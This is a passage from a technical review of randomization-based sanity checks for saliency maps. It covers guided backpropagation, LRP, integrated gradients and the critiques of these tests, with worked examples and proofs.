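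### Shuffling the labels

The label randomization test, which Adebayo and colleagues call the data randomization test, changes the training data. They shuffled the labels of all the training pictures, so that a picture of a 7 might be labeled 2, and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of those pictures. Because shuffling destroys any connection between a picture and its label, the network could only memorize the labels, and it did no better than chance on new pictures. They then compared the explanations for this network with those for a network trained on the true labels, using the same test pictures.

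Unlike a network filled with random numbers, the memorizing network has been fully trained, and its weights fit its data. It lacks only the relationship between pictures and correct labels, so the test isolates whether an explanation depends on that relationship. This test is the experimental version of the example of CT scans with random diagnoses. A medical use was plausible, since another group had already built guided backpropagation into a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images, as Adebayo and colleagues point out.

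They ran this test on the two small networks, with MNIST and Fashion MNIST, but not on ImageNet. The table shows the results alongside those for random weights.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes, but SSIM stays high | Map changes and breaks up into separate patches |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Outline survives, signs do not | Outline survives, many signs change |
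| Guided backpropagation | No change when later layers are random | Some visible change, but most of the digit still gets positive scores |

For guided backpropagation, the evidence from the labels is weaker than the evidence from the weights. The memorizing network's map did change, so this isn't an invariance in the strict sense. It is still a serious problem for viewers, because the map highlighted the digit and someone who saw only that map would have had no reason to distrust it.

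### Why the outline survives

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the input, so black pixels, whose value is zero, always score zero. To test how much the input alone shapes the explanation, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with two unrelated lists of random numbers and multiplied each by the same input. The input's structure dominated both products, especially when many of its pixels were zero, as in MNIST.

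A rough calculation reproduces the gap between how the maps looked and how they ranked. Suppose four fifths of a picture's pixels are black (zero) and the rest are equally bright, and that we multiply the picture by two unrelated random gradients. By absolute score, the black pixels tie for last place in both maps and the bright pixels fill the top fifth. The order of the bright pixels differs between the maps, but this barely lowers the rank correlation, which is about 0.98. By signed score, the black pixels tie in the middle and each bright pixel lands at the top or the bottom at random, so the correlation is about zero. If only absolute values were shown, the two maps would look like the same digit even though their gradients are unrelated.

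Maps that leave out the input also tend to look like edge drawings. Adebayo and colleagues traced this to convolution, using a single-layer network. The network slides one 3×3 filter over a grey picture, applies a ReLU to the response at each position, and adds up the results. Each pixel contributes to nine of these ReLU units, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to the active ones. In a uniform region, the units all respond alike, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some units switch on or off, and the gradient changes.

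One row of pixels is enough to show the effect. Let the filter have the weights (−2, 1, 2), and let the row have brightness 5 on the left and 1 on the right:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response before the ReLU | 5 | 5 | 5 | −3 | −7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

(The row continues in both directions.) The gradient is 1 everywhere except around the drop in brightness, so the map shows where the brightness changes but not which side is brighter. Nobody trained this filter to find edges. Other weights would give different numbers near the drop, and if all the weights were positive, the map would not show the drop at all, because every unit would stay active. But a random filter usually has weights of both signs, so a sharp enough edge can show up in the map of an untrained network.

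Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen when many convolutional layers are stacked, but they do not prove it. When they blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the methods that had failed, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, gave maps that looked much like those for the full photograph.

### A proof that later layers drop out

Guided backpropagation belongs to a family of methods that work backwards through the network with modified rules. Sixt and colleagues tested eight of these methods and found that seven ignored the later layers. They also proved why this happens for several of them.

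These methods start with an amount of "relevance" at the score they explain and pass it down layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. One popular rule passes down only positive contributions. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 6, 4 and −3 from three units in the layer below, where each contribution is the lower unit's output times the connecting weight. The rule drops the −3 and divides the relevance in proportion to the other two, so the three lower units receive shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. In general,

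Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( [wⱼᵢhᵢ]⁺ / Σₖ [wⱼₖhₖ]⁺ ) · Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, hᵢ is the output of lower unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight that connects them, and [ ]⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation use this rule, as does one version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), a widely used family of such methods.

The shares for a whole layer form a matrix without negative entries, and passing relevance through several layers means multiplying their matrices. Take layers of two units that all have the matrix

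[[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]

so that each unit sends 0.6 of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 0.4 to the other. Let (1, 0) be the relevance that the top of the network sends down for the label "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog".

| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
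| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

After three layers, the explanations for "cat" and "dog" are almost the same. Each layer mixes the relevance a little more, and without negative numbers no later layer can undo the mixing. The product of the matrices approaches [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], which has rank one because it sends every starting point to a multiple of the same vector, (1, 1). Once the product has rank one, the layers above can change only the length and sign of the result. Saliency maps are usually rescaled before viewing, which removes differences in length.

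Sixt and colleagues prove this for long products in general. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be matrices of bounded size, with no negative entries, that converge to a limit. Their product then approaches a matrix of rank one, unless the limit has a column of zeros or two orthogonal columns. Two columns with no negative entries are orthogonal only if they have no non-zero entry in the same place. This means that two units send their relevance to entirely different units below, so the relevance from one can't mix with the relevance from the other.

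The columns of the first matrix span a cone. When that matrix is multiplied by the next one, each column of the product is a sum of the original columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. Outside the excluded cases, the cone narrows towards a single line as more matrices are multiplied.

Real networks have finitely many layers, so the theorem doesn't show how much mixing happens in practice. In simulations with random matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights, the columns of non-negative matrix products became identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolution slows the mixing because each unit passes relevance only to its own neighbourhood. Filters one pixel wide mix relevance separately at each position in the picture, but 3×3 filters have overlapping neighbourhoods, so relevance spreads between positions, especially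 in late layers, where the picture has shrunk to a 7×7 grid.

### Measuring the loss in trained networks

To measure the mixing in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues chose a layer, replaced the relevance there with two random vectors, passed both down to the input, and recorded the cosine similarity between them at each layer. A value near 1 means that whatever the layers above might have contributed has been lost. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network with connections that skip layers), both trained on ImageNet, and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They followed 1,000 paths, using 200 images and five random vectors per image.

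The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly every modified method. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and a version of LRP that is equivalent to gradient times input in networks of this type. Even in the six-layer network, the median for the positive-only version of LRP was above 0.999999. Another version of LRP, which weights negative contributions heavily, mixed less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy.

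They also ran two tests on the maps themselves. First, in the cascade, maps from the methods that mix stayed almost identical to the originals even after some of the convolutional layers had been randomized. Second, they explained a random label instead of the correct one. The methods that mix gave almost the same map for both labels, with an SSIM close to 1, while the other methods gave values between 0.4 and 0.8. For a picture containing a cat and a dog, the positive-only version of LRP gave maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" that a viewer could not tell apart.

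Negative numbers can prevent this. The matrix [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]] rotates every vector by the same angle, so the relevance for "cat" and "dog" stays at right angles however many layers it passes through. Apart from the disguised gradient, DeepLIFT was the only method in the family that avoided the problem, and it uses negative relevance. It compares the network's outputs for the input with those for a reference input and propagates the differences. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but the two can mix at a layer because a negative weight turns one into the other. To test whether this mixing was the reason, Sixt and colleagues removed it. Positive and negative relevance then each went through a chain of matrices that the theorem covers, and the altered DeepLIFT lost the information from the later layers as the other methods did.

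The theory is less complete for some methods, such as PatternAttribution, which multiplies the network's weights by estimates of where the useful signal lies in each layer's input. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that products of the resulting matrices must approach rank one, and supported the claim with measurements on a single set of estimates. They also accept that ignoring the later layers may be harmless for some tasks. For example, one group had used LRP to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where simple local features predict the disease and a scan doesn't contain evidence for competing labels. Similarly, most ImageNet pictures have one main object, so nobody had noticed that the map for another label would look the same.

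### Guided backpropagation as a copy of the input

The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which applies a ReLU to the backward signal and so isn't a product of fixed matrices. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed it separately in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary of the result, guided backpropagation and the older DeconvNet method are, under certain conditions, invariant to replacing the weights with random draws from a normal distribution, because both seem to partly reconstruct the input.

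A network with one hidden layer shows how a method can do this. Let the score be

f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ·x)

where hidden unit i has a list of incoming weights wᵢ and one outgoing weight vᵢ, and all the weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The gradient is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over the active units. Half of the outgoing weights are negative, so the terms tend to cancel, and what remains looks like noise. Guided backpropagation adds up the same terms but leaves out the units with a negative vᵢ. A unit is active only when wᵢ·x is above zero, which means that its incoming weights happen to point roughly towards x. Adding up many such lists of weights, each multiplied by a positive number, averages out their differences and leaves the direction they share, which is that of x. With enough hidden units, the map is a copy of the picture, whatever the random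 numbers were.

This explains why guided backpropagation gives such attractive maps: a partial copy of a photograph has clean outlines.

### What each route can establish

An experiment can disprove an exact invariance with a single case. If one change to the weights changes one map, the method isn't exactly invariant to the weights. Finding no change is less conclusive, because maps that stay the same for some networks and pictures could still change for others. Only a proof can show that an invariance holds for every network that meets its assumptions. The theorem of Sixt and colleagues describes an infinite product, so they needed measurements to show that six layers can be enough.

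Anyone who can run a method can also test it by randomizing a network and looking at the result, without knowing how the method works. Such experiments brought the problem with guided backpropagation to wide attention, and Sixt and colleagues first noticed failures in other methods the same way. But an experiment doesn't show why a result occurred. If the explanation map doesn't change after randomization, the cause might be the method, the similarity measure, the display or, as in 2018, partly a bug.

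A proof shows why a method has an invariance, so it also lets us predict which changes to the method will help. Sixt and colleagues used their theorem to examine repairs that others had proposed. One repair treats the final, fully connected layers like gradient times input and uses the usual LRP rule only for the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, its maps do change when the weights are randomized. But the mixing starts again in the convolutional layers, and the later layers can only make regions of the map stronger or weaker. They can't change which details stand out within a region. The randomization test alone would not have revealed this limit, because it shows that the map changed but not what kinds of change are possible.

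### A pass as a credential

Adebayo and colleagues hoped their paper would lead to more rigorous evaluation, and said it was not a verdict on existing methods. Researchers now often use the tests to recommend a new method rather than to rule one out. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) propose a method that attributes a classifier's output to wavelet coefficients, which describe an image, a sound or a volume as a sum of patterns at different positions and scales. In an appendix, they run a weight randomization test on ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The correlation with the original explanations falls as more layers are randomized, and they conclude that the method is sensitive to the model's parameters.

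The correlation falls less for the version of the method that builds on integrated gradients. Kasmi and colleagues attribute the remaining similarity to the networks themselves, since even random networks favour coarse patterns over fine ones. They suggest using this version to study how much a model relies on each scale, but part of that scale profile would evidently be the same without any training. Training does affect the profile, since they also find that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks rely more on coarse scales than ordinary ones do. To see what training has added, a user would first have to subtract the profile of a random network.

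The order of randomization matters too. The procedure, as the paper describes it, starts with the first convolutional layer and ends with the output layer, the reverse of the original cascade. Randomizing the first layer changes the input to every later layer and the last step of any backward pass, so even the positive-only version of LRP would probably show a large change immediately. The failure that Sixt and colleagues found appears only when the later layers change and the early ones don't, so a test that starts with the first layer can't rule it out.

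*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) reports that the saliency maps of an image classifier designed to be interpretable pass the randomization test. The classifier limits the mixing of information between patches of the picture, so that its score for a label is a sum of one contribution per patch, and these contributions form the map. The correlations between the maps before and after the weights are randomized drop below 0.5 and then level off. This shows that the map depends on the weights, but so would a map with its pixels shuffled in a secret order. The result therefore doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The classifier's design is better evidence, because it guarantees that the patch contributions add up to the score.

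The tests also appear in proposals for reporting standards. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions includes the result of at least one of the two randomization tests. They call the tests necessary but not sufficient, and a separate item covers measures of faithfulness and stability. However, their summary of published results gives integrated gradients and gradient times input unqualified ticks for both tests, citing the 2018 paper. That paper found that an analyst could mistake the maps of a network trained on random labels for legitimate ones. The ticks are fair when a program reads the signed scores, but not when a person looks at the absolute values.

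The checklist has a separate item for whether authors display signed or absolute scores. A reader could combine the two items to work out whether a reported pass applies to the image shown, if the authors also say which similarity measure they used and which layers they randomized first.

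## Can a method fail a randomization test without being blind to the model?

A method that depends on the model can still fail a randomization test. The similarity measure may give a high score to two maps that have little in common. The trained and random networks may both respond to the same part of the picture, in which case their maps should match. Replacing only some of a network's weights may also leave much of its behaviour intact. Critics of Adebayo and colleagues' tests have demonstrated each of these problems. They accept that an explanation of a model should depend on the model, and dispute only what a failed test proves.

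### Missing signs and black pixels

The earliest objection came from Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients. *A Note About* replied to the short 2018 paper that had reported a rank correlation of nearly 1 between the integrated gradients of trained and randomized networks on MNIST. That analysis used absolute scores and included every pixel. Black pixels always score zero with a black baseline, and they make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST picture, so the two maps agree on most pixels regardless of the weights.

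The rough calculation in the previous section put the resulting correlation at about 0.98. More generally, if a share p of the pixels in a large picture score zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation is

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

which is still 0.86 when only half the pixels are black. Sundararajan and Taly ran a simulation with random scores and also got more than 0.8 at one half.

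They then recomputed the correlations for 50 MNIST pictures. With the signs restored, the correlation fell to 0 as the randomization proceeded. With absolute scores but without the black pixels, it dropped sharply once the output layer was random and then levelled off at about 0.4. The remaining similarity comes from multiplying by the input: two maps with random gradients for the same picture had an average correlation of 0.424. Handwritten strokes have bright centres and grey edges, so the centres tend to outrank the edges in any map of this kind. (If the fainter half of the pixels always ranked below the brighter half, unrelated gradients would give a correlation of 0.75.)

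Sundararajan and Taly also redrew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colours. As the network was randomized, parts of a figure 8 flipped from positive to negative, and the map, which had highlighted whole strokes, became fragmented. The sum of the scores shrank towards zero, because a random network no longer assigns the original label a high probability. Rescaling each map for display hides this shrinkage. Their defence covered only one method on one data set, and they said it didn't show that attribution methods are trustworthy.

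The longer 2018 paper addressed most of these points by adding maps that separate positive from negative scores, signed correlations, and the random-vector experiment described in the previous section. But Adebayo and colleagues kept the warning about pictures, and they defended the rescaling by arguing that viewers usually can't see the sum of the scores. The remaining dispute was about what people notice, and neither paper included a test with viewers.

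Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the factor x − x′. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this factor. On an Inception image classifier, the SSIM between the original and randomized maps was almost twice as high with the factor as without it. They advise users to compare both versions. The two versions measure different things, though, because without the factor the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

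They ran the same test on text, using the language model BERT, which they had trained further to classify sentences as positive or negative. Randomization changed the explanations almost completely, with or without the factor. BERT represents each word or fragment of a word as a long list of numbers, which has no visible outline to preserve. Researchers score a word or fragment by adding up the scores of the numbers in its list, and positive and negative scores tend to cancel.

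Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that these methods are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images, but they used SSIM for the images and cosine similarity for the text. They also computed the signed rank correlation, which was close to zero for both. At least part of the difference therefore comes from the choice of measure. They also averaged over only ten examples of each kind.

### When the object fills the picture

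An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a network with random weights may respond mainly to the digit, as a trained network does. A correct map would then highlight the digit for both networks, and we would learn nothing about the method from a close match between the two maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and suggested that it also applies to ImageNet, where most pictures have one centred object. If the task question is "which pixels does the model respond to?", the trained and random networks may have the same answer as well as the same explanation, so there is no mismatch.

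They formalize the point with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The variables are the task T (a distribution of pictures and labels), the picture X, the choice M between a trained and a random model, and the resulting map S. There are arrows from T to X and M, because the task determines both the pictures and what the trained model learns, and arrows from X and M to S. The task is thus a common cause of the model and the picture. The standard remedy for a common cause is to compute the effect separately for each of its values and take a weighted average:

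Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original test is the special case in which only ordinary classification tasks have weight.

Yona and Greenfeld call the problem "confounding", a slightly odd name for it. The experimenter chooses the network and gives both networks the same picture, so a hidden common cause can't produce or conceal a difference between the maps. The formula does show that the effect of training on a map depends on the training task, so maps that match on one task may not match on another.

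To test this, they built tasks in which a trained network should respond to different things from a random one:

- **Half-deleted digits.** They deleted the bottom half of an MNIST digit with probability one half and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation gave this network a clearly different map from that of a random network.
- **Added shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label.
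- **Paired images.** They placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with the label always coming from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso. A ResNet-18 that they fine-tuned on such pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its map highlighted only the espresso, whereas the maps of a random network and of the same network before fine-tuning covered both pictures.

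Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed all of these tests. The evidence is example maps without similarity scores, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation isn't invariant to the weights in general, because its maps for the same picture differ depending on whether the network was trained on shapes or digits.

The result is harder to compare with the failure that Sixt and colleagues found, which concerned the later layers. Networks trained separately differ in every layer, so differences in the early layers could explain the new maps. The fine-tuned network is the most informative case because it started from the same weights as one of the networks it was compared with. But Yona and Greenfeld do not report how much each layer changed, so even in this case we cannot tell whether the later layers changed the maps.

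They accept the principle behind the tests but conclude that the condition may be "too weak" to distinguish between methods once researchers vary the task. This follows partly from their own formula. If even one task makes the maps differ, the average will generally be different from zero, no matter how many other tasks leave the map unchanged. A user with an ordinary digit classifier has only one task, and a method's success on half-deleted digits doesn't make it more useful for that task.

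The result can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) studies networks that find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them. On the detector EfficientDet-D0, guided backpropagation behaves much like the gradient and gives noisy maps, probably because EfficientDet mostly uses a smooth activation function, which leaves guided backpropagation few ReLUs to modify. On another detector, Faster R-CNN, the maps stayed more similar after complete randomization, which the paper attributes to a checkerboard pattern. The paper concludes from 15 images that every method passes overall, although one caption reports a failure for Faster R-CNN.

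### Noise gets the best score

A third objection concerns both the measure and the randomization. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, start with SSIM. For patches A and B in the same place on two maps, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it equals

[(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

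where C₁ and C₂ are constants. They prove that, if the means are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the expected score is lowest when the covariance is zero. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance. Since a low similarity counts as a good result, a method that returned random numbers would do best of all.

Noise can even make a method that is completely blind to the model appear sensitive to it. Consider a method that returns the same edge map for every network, plus fresh noise with r times the variance of the edges. If the means are equal and the constants negligible, the SSIM between the maps for two networks is 1/(1 + r). It is 1 without noise, 0.5 when the noise and edges have equal variance, and 0.1 when the noise has nine times the variance of the edges.

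This matters for the original ranking because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically that they resemble noise. Binder and colleagues argue that this partly explains the low similarity scores of the gradient and its relatives, and that the score alone can't separate the effect of noise from a real response to the randomized parameters. Rank correlation has the same problem as SSIM, since unrelated noise also minimizes its absolute value.

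Other measures can make a method appear to fail even though its map has changed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in explanation map and reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the maps from before and after full randomization, which looks like a clear failure. But the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 10.9%, about what would be expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and nearly equal. For example, (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 even though their rankings are opposite.

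### What survives above and below the random layers

The cascade starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. Write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the untouched lower part and g is the randomized upper part. If φ doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does f, whatever the weights in g. A correct attribution therefore gives that pixel a score of zero before and after g is randomized.

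Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16's layers up to layer 12 and randomized the rest, using five sets of random weights. The LRP maps for pictures of a fish, a golf ball and a church kept much of their structure. The surface of a lake, for instance, was already irrelevant to the output of layer 12, and it stayed irrelevant after the randomization.

Skip connections preserve even more. In a ResNet, they carry a signal around a group of layers and add it to the group's output. Randomizing a layer inside the group changes one term of the sum and leaves the other as it was:

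f(x) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

where θ stands for the randomized weights. In ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues randomized one layer at a time and found that the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet labels still correlated strongly with the original scores. In one such case, the LRP map also stayed largely the same. A method whose map changed completely would have given a false impression of a network whose output had changed only in part.

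This is a good defence against a bad result in the layer-by-layer test, but a weaker one for the cascade. The cascade randomizes the final layer first, and no skip connection goes around that layer. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that this first step alone reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet to about 0.001, the level of guessing. The lower layers still detect the same features, but the connection between those features and the labels is lost. If a user asks why the network chose a label, the answer has changed, and a map that stays the same doesn't match it.

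Binder and colleagues also prove that strong features tend to stay strong. Suppose that one group of units has activations at least K times as large as those of another group, and that a unit above combines them with random weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the total from the large activations is positive, the probability that the total from the small ones matches or exceeds it is at most

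1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(n_S/n_L))

where n_S and n_L are the numbers of small and large activations. With K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. With 100 small activations for every large one, it rises to 25%. The theorem covers a single unit, and Binder and colleagues rely on examples to suggest that whole networks behave similarly.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, doubt that large activations are the reason. On VGG-16, they sent back to the input either the largest 10% of a layer's activations or the smallest 10% of its positive ones. The two resulting maps differed when the activations came from a lower layer, but not when they came from higher layers. They think guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP barely change because both partly copy the input through the mechanism described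 earlier for a network with one hidden layer, which still works when the weights are random.

Their account predicts that a different change to the later layers would alter the map. When Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights to zero instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25% of the input connections in a fully connected layer, the guided backpropagation map did lose much of its content. So the method is sensitive to some changes in the later layers, though it is nearly blind to the replacement of learned weights by random ones.

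A recent case shows how hard it is to interpret a partial cascade. *FedXCrop*, a November 2026 paper on detecting crop diseases, ran one on 40 pictures from its apple classes. The rank correlations with the original maps in *FedXCrop* (2026) were:

| Randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Four more blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
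| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad "partly fails" because low-level image structure determines much of its map. But the untouched lower layers could also have kept the correlation high, as Binder and colleagues would predict. The last row is easier to interpret because no trained layer remains, and the two methods are much closer there.

### The conflict with occlusion tests

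Binder and colleagues took up the subject because two kinds of test ranked explanation methods differently. An occlusion test hides the regions that a map scores highest and measures how far the network's confidence in its label falls. Binder and colleagues ran one on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but the randomization test with SSIM had ranked the gradient methods higher.

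The results are less contradictory than they look, because the tests measure different things. Occlusion measures whether a map finds regions that one fixed network needs. A method might find them from the picture alone, since most image classifiers need the outline of the main object. The experiment didn't include an edge detector, which would have been a useful comparison. Zheng and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a pixel with a high guided backpropagation score feeds many active units, so hiding it is bound to disturb the network. Success at occlusion suggests that guided backpropagation can locate useful regions in ordinary pictures, but it doesn't show that the map would reveal an unusual network, such as one that relies on something other than the main object.

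Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion tests have their own faults, since blurred pictures are unlike the training data and different ways of hiding a region give different results. They add that randomization has a fault similar to the first, because it produces a network that nobody would deploy. The label randomization test largely avoids this complaint, because it uses a network that has memorized random labels. That network has no untouched layers and resembles what a user might get from a badly corrupted data set.

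They recommend using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization affects the explanation, not to rank methods. In the 2023 conference version, Binder and colleagues add that starting the randomization from the input might avoid some of the trouble with large activations, and suggest comparing maps only on features to which the lower layers respond. These refinements have to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would no longer be general.

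Researchers have followed this advice unevenly. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections and calls the test a complementary diagnostic, but still treats lower similarity as a sign of stronger dependence on the weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because activation scales survive when randomization starts at the top. That is a reason to distrust partial randomization with any measure, but the paper's main comparison randomizes every convolutional and linear layer. One of its two remaining measures is the rank correlation of absolute scores, which Sundararajan and Taly objected to in 2018.

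### Repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues proposed a smooth version of the parameter randomization test. It averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing it, which removes much of the noise in the gradient, and it randomizes the layers from the input upwards. As a result, the similarity scores of the gradient methods rose strongly, while those of guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP barely changed. This supports Binder and colleagues' claim that noise had made the gradient look better on the test than it should. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for about a tenth of the gap.

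Averaging also changes the method being tested. If users see the noisy map, a score for the smoothed map may not apply to what they see, as Hedström and colleagues recognize.

The efficient version does without a similarity measure. It sorts the scores in a map into 100 bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram (a measure of how evenly the scores are spread over the bins), and reports the relative increase after the whole network has become random:

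(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

where e is the original map and ê the new one. The idea is that a random network's output is more disordered, so its explanation should be too. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranks above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the original order.

That reversal deserves little weight. A histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If randomization moved every score to a different pixel, the map would change completely but the test would measure no change. In some settings, purely random attributions also ranked slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

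Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by measuring whether each test's results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. A perfect test would score 1. Each new version beat the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, often by less than the margin of error, with scores between about 0.53 and 0.74. They also found that every explanation method changed to some degree under randomization, so all of them pass the yes-or-no test.

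This includes guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP, whose maps seemed almost unaffected when randomization began at the output but changed when it began at the input. As with the wavelet method in the previous section, a map that changes when randomization starts in the first layer doesn't show that the later layers affect it.

A 2025 successor, *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, proposes Generalised Explanation Faithfulness, a criterion that combines tests that disturb the model or the input into one measure of how well an explanation aligns with its model. It is meant to make separate, task-specific tests unnecessary. Yona and Greenfeld's experiments suggest that such tests are needed, because the same method gave different results on different tasks.

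### Which rejections survive

The gradient and Grad-CAM still pass the randomization test, but the gradient's lower similarity score is no reason to prefer it to a method with smoother maps. The objection about signs is right for integrated gradients and gradient times input when a program reads the signed scores, but the warning still holds when a person looks at absolute scores.

Guided backpropagation is the hardest case. Its results depend on how the two networks differ:

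| Comparison | Where the networks differ | Guided backpropagation map |
|---|---|---|
| Sixt and colleagues, random last layer | Last layer only | Stays the same |
| Adebayo and colleagues, shuffled labels | Potentially every layer | Changes, but still highlights the digit |
| Yona and Greenfeld, digits with added shapes | Potentially every layer | Highlights the object that determines the label |
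| Hedström and colleagues, randomization from the input | Early layers first | Changes |
| Zheng and colleagues, most weights set to zero | Later layers | Loses much of its content |

The method does not ignore the model's weights altogether. Training visibly changes its maps even for ordinary photographs. Zheng and colleagues found that the map for a random VGG-16 resembled the whole picture, while the map for the trained network kept the edges of a bird and lost the leaves and branches behind it. They suggest reading the map as a picture of the information that gets through the network rather than as a set of importance scores.

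Guided backpropagation is still unsuitable for finding out why a network gave one label rather than another, or for checking whether its final layers work. Two networks can share their early layers, give different labels and still have the same guided backpropagation map. The bug in the original code, dropped signs and a noisy measure don't explain this failure, because the map itself stays the same. Binder and colleagues' argument about untouched layers doesn't justify it either, because the reasons for the label have changed.

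The same limit applies to the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM maps, but not to their coarse regions, which depend on the later layers. A user who needs only the regions can use the Grad-CAM map alone, which lacks the sharp edges that make the combined map look more informative than it is.

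## What if a method reacts to changes that should not matter?

The opposite mismatch is a missing invariance, where the explanation changes although the answer to the task question stays the same. Kindermans and colleagues tested for this by adding a constant to every input, a routine step in preparing data. One programmer might store a pixel's brightness as a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), while another stores it as a number from −1 to 0. If the second programmer adjusts the network to match, it processes every picture exactly as before. Someone who asks which strokes made the network classify a digit as an 8 should therefore get the same answer from both versions.

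### Shifting the input

The adjustment happens in the first layer. Each unit there computes w·x + b before its ReLU, where b is a constant called the bias. Suppose we add a vector m to every input and replace b with b − w·m. Then

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

so the later layers receive the same numbers and the prediction is the same. The weights haven't changed, and neither has the gradient.

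Take a single unit with weight 2, bias 0 and an input of 0.5. Its output is 1. After a shift of −1, the input is −0.5, the bias is 2, and the output is 2 × (−0.5) + 2, which is still 1. The attributions are:

| Method | Brightness from 0 to 1 | Brightness from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1 | 1 |

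Gradient times input changes sign, so a pixel that seemed to support the label now seems to count against it. Integrated gradients does the same if the baseline is the number zero. With a black baseline, the score stays at 1 because black moves from 0 to −1 along with every other pixel value.

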